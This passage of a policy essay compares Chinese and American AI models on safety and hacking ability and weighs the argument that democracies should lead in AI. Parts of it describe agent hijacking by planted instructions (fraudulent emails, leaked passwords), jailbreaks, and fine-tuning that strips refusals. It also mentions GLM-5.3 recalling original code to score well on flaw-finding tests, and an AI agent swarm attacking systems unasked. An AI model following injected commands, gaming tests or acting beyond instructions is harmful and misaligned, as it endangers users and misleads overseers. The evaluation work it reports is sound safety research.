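O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but fails for general tendencies, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests. Willingness to help the secret police is one such tendency. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusal to do harmful things with one extra round of training. Hacking falls between precise knowledge and general tendencies. A developer can leave out papers on cybersecurity, but a model that is good at writing and repairing programs will still know much of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether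 filtering can separate attack from defence.

Even leaving a rare language out of the training data may not prevent misuse. A model trained without any Uyghur text would be little use for reading Uyghurs' messages, but the Chinese police have plenty of Uyghur text and could use it to teach the model the language. Leaving the language out would also deprive Uyghurs of a useful tool.

Even for biology, these measures hinder a government less than they hinder a small group. The fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about a hundred dollars to rent. Good data is harder to get. The dataset used for the attack and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make, and really dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That difficulty could stop a terrorist cell, but a state weapons programme has its own virologists and files.

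### Comparing developers on evidence

In September 2025, CAISI published the best-known safety comparison of Chinese and American models. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) through 19 sets of tests. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

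The instructions in this test came from an outsider, not the user. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser, and an outsider can hide commands in a message or web page that the agent reads. NIST calls this agent hijacking. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away their users' passwords. CNAS cites the figure of 12 in the summary of its report on Chinese AI without explaining that the instructions come from an outsider, so a reader could think DeepSeek's models are more obedient to criminals or police.

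This weakness is a drawback for a government that wants to use the model. If a PLA office has a DeepSeek agent read foreign documents, foreign intelligence services could plant commands in them. The figure is a good reason for an American bank to be careful with DeepSeek, but it does not support the transfer claim.

When users made openly malicious requests with a common trick for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. This suggests that DeepSeek took less care. The difference matters for hosted services but much less for downloaded weights, because fine-tuning removes almost all of gpt-oss's refusals too.

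The developer Eric Hartford, who publishes models without refusals himself, called the evaluation political and pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, certainly used it politically, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A test of seven models can't establish either claim. The figure of 12 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often either group failed, and it doesn't give a separate result for gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models with public weights. It also depends on which attacks the testers used. NIST had earlier found that testers have to keep inventing new attacks and try each one several times to get realistic results.

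The charge of bias is weaker against CAISI's staff than against Lutnick. In 2025 they found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less money. But they tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, that it was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven tests. That evaluation covered ability and cost but not hijacking or refusals, so the figure of 12 describes models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

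Developers who publish weights are better judged by whether they tested the version of the model that an attacker would build. OpenAI reported such tests for gpt-oss. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model, from any country, whose developer had reported such tests before release. By this measure, Meta and Mistral belong with DeepSeek and Alibaba.

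## The argument that democracies should lead in AI

The case for democratic leadership is mostly about models that nobody has built yet. Its supporters expect AI that matches or beats the best people at almost all mental work, which the literature calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), or superintelligence once it is far better than people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Supporters want democracies to have such AI first, and their reasons come down to five premises:

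1. Powerful AI gives its holder great military power and great power to repress people.
2. Whoever leads in AI can shape what happens next.
3. Democracies are less likely than autocracies to abuse that power.
4. Democracies can gain a lead and keep it.
5. Seeking the lead doesn't create greater dangers than it averts.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. Someone who fears Chinese surveillance and trusts American courts should still reject the conclusion if the lead would vanish within weeks, or if pursuing it would start a war. The premises bear on open weights only because a developer that publishes its best model gives up its lead, so supporters of the argument have some reason to want the very best models hosted rather than published.

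### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the coming decade of AI. He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and he wanted the American government to run the effort to build it. The following month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in the Washington Post that a democratic vision for AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophical critique, quotes Aschenbrenner's essay to sum up the view it opposes.

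In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear an American project.

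By January 2026 Amodei was more worried. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. In May his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted them faster across its economy and army.

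Supporters have changed their minds most about speed. In 2024 Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wanted democracies to build quickly. By May 2026 Anthropic disliked the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow down. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

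Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*. If developers with a six-month lead slowed down by twelve months, they would finish six months behind their Chinese rivals. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but the current lead isn't long enough for that. In May, Anthropic put it at "at least several months". Amodei wants to widen the lead with tighter restrictions on China, which he expects to work over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He also wants China to agree to slow down. Until one of these succeeds, his plan allows a slowdown of only months. Even that is too much for some supporters of American leadership, as the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's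 AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, shows.

Amodei combines the old premise with the new caution in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he also proposes legal speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development.

Allies play a large part in these plans, but it isn't always clear what they would get. Amodei offers them the most in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay. Members of his coalition would share chips freely, defend each other and coordinate their safety rules, and the coalition would gradually admit countries that are less naturally aligned but willing to meet its standards. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, by contrast, a few companies lead, and "all are based in the US". The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines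 and chips, and the rest of the world mostly buys American AI.

The texts differ as much over what democracies themselves may do. Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on the constitutional checks that the American founders designed. Amodei doubts that existing law is enough. He wants courts to oversee autonomous weapons, which they might do with an "off switch", and he wants a complete ban on using such weapons at home. He would also stop agencies from buying up data on Americans for mass analysis, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's own. Coalition members would need similar safeguards. *2028* proposes no comparable safeguards. It recommends restricting China's access to chips, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI.

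### How much power, and how soon

Amodei supports the first premise by imagining 100 million artificial geniuses, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He concludes that AI will probably be the main source of any nation's military and economic power.

But even a data centre full of highly capable AI would depend on people to mine minerals. Bauschard writes that a country with a better model still needs factories, energy, parts, engineers, supply lines and trained units to field a fleet of drones. He also asks what a country would lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories and vehicles. A lead is dangerous to the other country only if it makes possible something that country can't counter, such as breaking into its weapons systems undetected.

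Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raises a related objection about timing in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, written about two weeks after *2028* appeared. Anthropic had claimed that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread and found that electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, there is much less reason to treat the next two years as decisive.

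Ding considers whether AI might be different because it can improve itself. In response, he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work. An army would have far more to reorganise. The experiment is weak evidence about later models, though, and Amodei reported in September that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Ding's joke that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away" looks weaker than it did in May.

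His point about armies is stronger, though how quickly they can put AI to use depends on the task. With early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could presumably have started looking for the same flaws just as quickly, since a hacking unit needs little besides computers. Using AI to supply an armoured division would take new equipment, new training and much internal debate. Police surveillance is closer to hacking, because many police forces already have the cameras and the data. The first premise is therefore more convincing for cyber operations and repression than for conventional war.

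### What a lead would allow

The strong form of the second premise is that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and can overpower everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead could give a country that advantage. If AI improves in steps, a country with AI at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could resemble Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, but Anthropic hopes for a lead of only one to two years.

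The usual reply is that a few months' lead could grow into an enormous gap in ability if AI speeds up AI research, a process called an intelligence explosion. But the faster AI improves, the less time its builders have to make sure they can control it, and if they lose control, no country has the advantage. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle because, as Katzke and Futerman note, a military advantage is decisive only if it defeats the other side's ability to retaliate. China could be far behind in AI and still deter an attack, so long as US leaders believed it could destroy one large American city.

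Anthropic argues more modestly that a lead of a year or two gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, makes their technology the world's default and strengthens their position in negotiations with China. This is much easier to believe, but the benefits are also smaller, so a country should accept less risk to obtain them.

Ding questions whether a leader could shape other countries' politics even in this modest way. He quotes two scholars of internet governance who compare the fear of exported Chinese authoritarianism with the old American belief that the internet would spread democracy, which it didn't do in China, Russia or Iran. If he is right, the same doubt applies to the hope in *2028* that American models will make repression harder abroad. But better tools do help rulers who already want to watch their citizens, and Chinese exports of surveillance AI have gone disproportionately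 to less democratic governments.

Ding also thinks it fanciful to divide the world into American and Chinese AI. The American search company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship. Leading in models may give a country less control over how people use AI than the word "leadership" suggests.

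### Power inside the winning democracy

Democracies have better ways to discover and stop abuse, at least of their own citizens. The third premise is weakened, however, because these safeguards developed in a world without superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that if an AI can defeat every foreign army, the few people who control it can also defeat everyone else at home. These people might be the managers of one company, the head of a government project or part of the security services. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would survive only if they chose to let it.

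Anthropic warns that AI could free autocrats from their dependence on human enforcers, but AI could do the same for elected leaders. Soldiers might refuse a president's order to seize ballot boxes because of the oath they swore, and using drones instead would remove that check.

Racing would make these dangers worse. When governments hide strategic projects from rivals, they hide them from voters, journalists and most legislators too. A race would also leave less time to pass laws. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that if the United States won, the resulting distribution of power would be unlikely to preserve liberal democracy.

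A supporter can reply that the third premise is comparative. Superintelligence might endanger American democracy, but China has no democracy to lose, and an American project would at least begin with courts, elections and a free press. This is a good reply if somebody is certain to build the system soon, but a poor reason to hurry. Amodei accepts most of the worry and therefore wants legal limits on democratic governments, but he opens *Policy on the AI Exponential* by complaining that Congress can take several years to act. The limits are unlikely to be in place in time unless the technology slows down, which is probably the best argument for his change of mind in September.

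### Keeping the lead

The United States and its allies are far ahead in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese models are nevertheless close behind American ones. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have made up the difference with smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and distillation from American models. If so, governments could widen the lead by blocking these practices, but tighter rules would achieve less if Chinese researchers are just very good at doing more with fewer chips.

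Ding lists Chinese developers' dependence on distillation among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions. He mostly argues that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims it had pirated books shouldn't complain about copying. That may be fair, but it is irrelevant to how much Chinese developers copy.

Theft could also end a lead suddenly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally have defences only up to the second or third of RAND's five grades of attack. If Chinese spies can steal a finished model, a two-year research lead may last only until they copy it. A rival that can't steal the model could instead sabotage or bomb the data centre.

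However, China might remain behind in practice even with equally good models. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, according to ChinAI, and Ding finds that China's army and civilian industry share technology less efficiently than America's. This supports the idea that democracies can keep an advantage, and suggests that a Chinese model catching up would be less alarming than it might seem.

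### Dangers of seeking the lead

Both sides of the debate agree that a close race is dangerous. Anthropic warns that if China were just behind, developers would skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It concludes that democracies should get far ahead, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that democracies shouldn't race.

Critics of racing also argue that it leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long before a stronger generation replaces the current one, so they know less when models reach each dangerous level of ability. Supporters of racing could reply that researchers can learn to control advanced models only by studying advanced models. That is true, but it doesn't follow that they should spend less time on each one.

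Another part of the argument is that controllable AI would solve only some of the problems. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still help a tyrant take over the world. Its existence might provoke a war, or people might hand so many decisions to such systems that they could no longer take them back. AI could also upset nuclear deterrence by helping one side find the other's missile submarines, since a country that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire early.

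Katzke and Futerman argue that espionage poses a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. If Chinese spies can copy the project, the United States gains no lasting lead. If they can't, China's leaders may see an attack as their last chance to avoid permanent domination, and a limited strike on data centres could seem less risky to them than waiting. Bauschard likewise writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

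Anthropic holds that an overwhelming lead would deter aggression. That may be true once the lead exists, but the most dangerous period is before then, while China can still act to prevent it. The danger also grows with the advantage Chinese leaders expect AI to give. If, like Ding, they expect AI to spread slowly and give nobody a decisive advantage, they have little reason to start a war over it. Supporters of a race therefore can't easily claim both that AI will decide the fate of the world and that China will accept losing.

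It is also unclear whether a large lead makes developers more careful. Ding cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which extra competitors make the outcome more dangerous under some conditions and safer under others. He adds that tighter chip controls will make Beijing less willing to cooperate on safety. So far, chip controls and some cooperation have coexisted. Amodei's November essay praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and supports export controls in the same sentence. However, a hotline is much less than an agreement to slow down.

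### Whether China is racing

People who argue that democracies should hurry to develop AI assume that a rival is hurrying too. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that China is racing to AGI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, has raised similar doubts in testimony. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments spent little on frontier models, that researchers still moved between countries and that many leading models were open-weight. A country in a desperate race would be unlikely to release its best models for its rival to download.

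Some of this evidence is now dated. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, two months after Anthropic wrote that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open publication. Anthropic also wrote that Beijing had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. However, the government programme it cites, AI+, is mainly about using AI throughout the economy, which is a different aim from building superintelligence first.

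Chinese companies compete hard. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. He sees no point in slowing down, because other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". This race between firms could produce superintelligence without any order from the Communist Party, so doubts about whether Beijing is seeking it are only partly reassuring.

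Whether China's leaders are committed to a race still matters for what Washington should do. If they aren't, American talk of winning one could persuade them to start. The American government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. When Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, the state-run Global Times quoted an expert who called such rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". The article doesn't show that Beijing has changed its plans, but American strategy documents are public and Chinese officials can read them.

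### When racing stops paying

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table to show why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for a country, but only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, which makes racing A's dominant choice. Racing gets A 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if B races. The same holds for B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 if both had held back, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

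The two philosophers then change the numbers in three stages. They lower the value of a race between two countries because of the catastrophes it could cause, lower the value of winning because it may not bring a decisive advantage, and raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation has benefits of its own.

| What happens | At the start | Counting catastrophes | Doubting the prize | Adding cooperation |
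|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting catastrophes makes the race worse for both countries, but racing remains dominant because sharing a dangerous race is still worth 1 to a country, while losing it is worth 0. When the value of racing alone falls to 3, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is strictly correct, because racing now only ties with restraint if the rival holds back. But racing is still never worse and sometimes better, so a government with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would race. Restraint is clearly the better response to a rival that holds back only in the last column, where cooperation is worth more. That extra value is the hardest of the three changes to justify with evidence.

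The paper could have made a stronger case. If the winner can't dominate the loser, losing isn't so bad, as the paper says in a footnote. The payoff of 0 for a country that holds back alone should therefore be higher. Once it exceeds 1, the payoff when both countries race, a country does better by holding back even when its rival races.

Adding probabilities to the example shows how much danger would lead a country to hold back. Suppose the original payoffs still apply, except that a catastrophe gives every country −10 points, whoever caused it. If racing alone carries more than about a 7% chance of catastrophe, it is worth less than the 3 points from mutual restraint (4 × 0.93 − 10 × 0.07 is roughly 3), so racing is no longer dominant. Now suppose a lone racer creates a 10% risk and a second racer raises it to 20%. A country whose rival is already racing gets −1 by holding back and −0.4 by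 joining in, so it joins. It would hold back only if its own entry pushed the total risk above 25%. The numbers are invented, but a real government would also have to estimate how much danger its own racing adds to the danger its rival has already created.

Game theorists call a situation a trust dilemma when each side's best choice is to do whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents one. With the payoffs in the last column of the table, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman use steeper payoffs, in which mutual restraint is worth 10, and these lower the threshold to one-ninth. They infer that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

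They also think inspections are feasible, because a superintelligence project would need data centres large enough to be visible by satellite. They expect a treaty covering all AI to fail because military and civilian uses are hard to separate, but think a treaty on superintelligence alone might work. However, satellite images show only the buildings, not whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a dangerous successor, and commercial companies do both. Inspectors would probably have to go inside, where they might learn things that either government wants to keep secret.

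Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that the great powers instead deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but wouldn't stop researchers from finding ways to do more with fewer chips. If cyberattacks failed, a government would have to either launch missiles or let the project continue.

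### A country's interest and everyone's

These payoffs are all to individual countries, and a choice that is good for one country may be bad for the world. The national argument for racing would apply to China as well as to the United States, since neither wants the other to dominate it. The moral argument can't apply equally to both, because it requires that the world as a whole do better if democracies win.

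Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the world. A government that cares only about its own survival considers extinction and conquest equally bad, so it chooses the 10% risk over the 20% risk and goes ahead.

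For humanity the calculation is different. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States stops, the risk of extinction falls from 10% to 2%, while the risk of Chinese domination rises from zero to 18%. Going ahead is then better only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination. Many people would think it far worse than that, because a dictatorship can end. Someone who expects AI to make dictatorship permanent might disagree, and Amodei takes that possibility seriously. But to settle the matter he has to compare the chances of each disaster, as well as point out that China is authoritarian.

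The moral argument also matters to people outside the United States. An American lead might protect Germans from Chinese pressure while leaving them dependent on decisions in Washington, where they can't vote. They would be better off under Amodei's coalition, if its members really shared control, than if every leading AI company were American.

### Who would hold the lead

"Democracies should lead" can mean that several democracies share the best AI, that the United States has it, or that one American company does. The evidence for the argument's third premise is about governments that voters and courts can check. It doesn't automatically apply to a company, since people who are affected by the company but aren't its customers can neither vote on what it does nor take their business elsewhere.

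In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. He wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, and he wants companies to divide power internally. His example of such a division is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic designed to hold itself to its mission.

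In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. When Amodei proposed slowing that competition down, Anthropic was ahead in it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains if everyone agrees to keep their places. Anthropic's stake in the outcome is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, both welcomed the proposal.

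The distrust is stronger in China. Liu wrote in his blog post that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that everyone should have open, cheap access to the best models. He has an interest in this, since DeepSeek publishes its models. In the same post, he broke off a sentence about how a communist future might look because he was afraid it wouldn't get past the censors.

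## How far open models trail the best closed ones

Chinese developers give away models that are only months behind the best American ones. The size of the gap depends on what the test measures. British testers placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro, published in April 2026, five months behind on short hacking exercises, while American testers placed it about eight months behind in general ability.

### Ways to measure a lead

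The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare test scores. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu published in June 2026, scored 51 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 56 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The five-point difference doesn't show whether a developer would need a week or a year to catch up. A high ranking can also hide a large gap. GLM-5.2 came third on the same company's test of writing business documents, with 1,266 points on the Elo scale used in chess, against 1,587 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Under the usual Elo formula, GLM-5.2's document would beat Fable 5's only about 14% of the time.

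Testers can also measure the gap in time, by counting the months between when a closed model first reached a score and when an open model matched it. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January, its successor scores 70 in early May, and an open model reaches 50 later in May. The open model is then four months and 20 points behind. If the successor had come out in June instead, the open model would still have been four months behind in May, but level in score. This method also doesn't show how long open models will take to reach 70, which is what someone defending a network wants to know. Developers keep some of their best models to themselves, so open models are further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale.

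A government that wants a model for a particular task cares most about whether the model can do it at all. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2%, more than twice Kimi K3's score. The gap was wider for the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

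Yet Kimi K3 completed the institutes' whole 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. If attempts are independent, a hacking unit that tries twenty times with Kimi K3 has an 88% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders, though, and real ones would probably notice some of the failed attempts.

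CAISI also combines results from many tests into one scale, on which a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would rise to 91%, and one that solves it 1% of the time would rise to about 9%. A model already at 99% has almost no room to improve. The same gain could therefore matter much more to a hacking unit than to an office that translates intercepted letters, where it could make hardly any difference.

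### Open against closed, Chinese against American

The gap between open and closed models now nearly coincides with the gap between China and the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. People often treat the two gaps as the same, but they could easily diverge. If Beijing banned publication, open models would fall further behind even if Chinese laboratories kept pace. If OpenAI published its best model, open models would catch up at once without any Chinese developer having improved. The gap between open and closed models matters more to Iran, which relies on published models, while the gap between the two countries matters more to the PLA, which can ask Chinese companies for unpublished ones.

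The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Since 2023 the top model has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart, so the same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points.

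*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. Testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. A data analyst could do some of them, while others needed ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4 Pro.

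The delays were longer in full simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was new. The institute considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of what it's doing during a long task.

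| Source and date | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| NIST, May 2026 | V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
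| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | 4 months |

The last two rows come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which matches the model with GPT-5.2 in general ability and with Opus 4.6 at hacking. The delay therefore differs between the two abilities, even with the same tester and model. The hacking gap has narrowed since the British institute measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, while Epoch AI's gap in general ability has grown slightly. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests, because developers can train for public benchmarks more easily than for a government's private ones.

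None of these figures accounts for price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated 28 cents for V4 Pro. Hackers could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, and repeated attempts can make up for some lack of skill. AISI's testers also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, whereas a determined user would.

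### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for it in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the comparison probably favors its model. Even so, beating Fable 5 on a third of them puts Kimi K3 much closer to the frontier in general than it was at exploiting flaws in Chrome.

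Zhipu, whose contacts with the PLA worry the House committees, made progress on that weakness within a month. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published them on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu fine-tuned GLM-5.2 rather than training a new model from scratch. The result roughly tied with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, so that index alone would have shown no advance in open models.

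By Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 is level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 to 83.8) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4 to 78.0). These scores are hard to compare with other testers' results. In one exploit test, for example, Zhipu adjusted the time limit to each model's speed, as noze points out.

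The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner report that an American developer, which they do not name, found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. The developer is Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview and announced it in April 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers had worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to combine several into one working attack. The company therefore gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

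On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong hacking abilities. Zhipu had published the model's weights less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so Zhipu's delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making a free rival look reckless, but CAISI had run its own tests and, on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking.

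That ranking compares GLM-5.3 only with other open models, and its ability to build exploits doesn't mean it builds them as well as Mythos Preview does. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen the same progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, more than eight months earlier. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute compared it with its predecessor instead and found it more than twice as capable at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超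 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular also found a problem with a common way of testing how well models find security flaws. Testers often take open-source code, plant a flaw in it and ask the model to find it. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed the original code from memory, which contributed to its answer. A model that remembers the original can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous. In real software, the remembered version usually contains the flaw too, so memory helps much less. Closed models do the same, so the scores of both open and closed models may be too high, and nobody knows by how much in either case.

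### How much distillation explains

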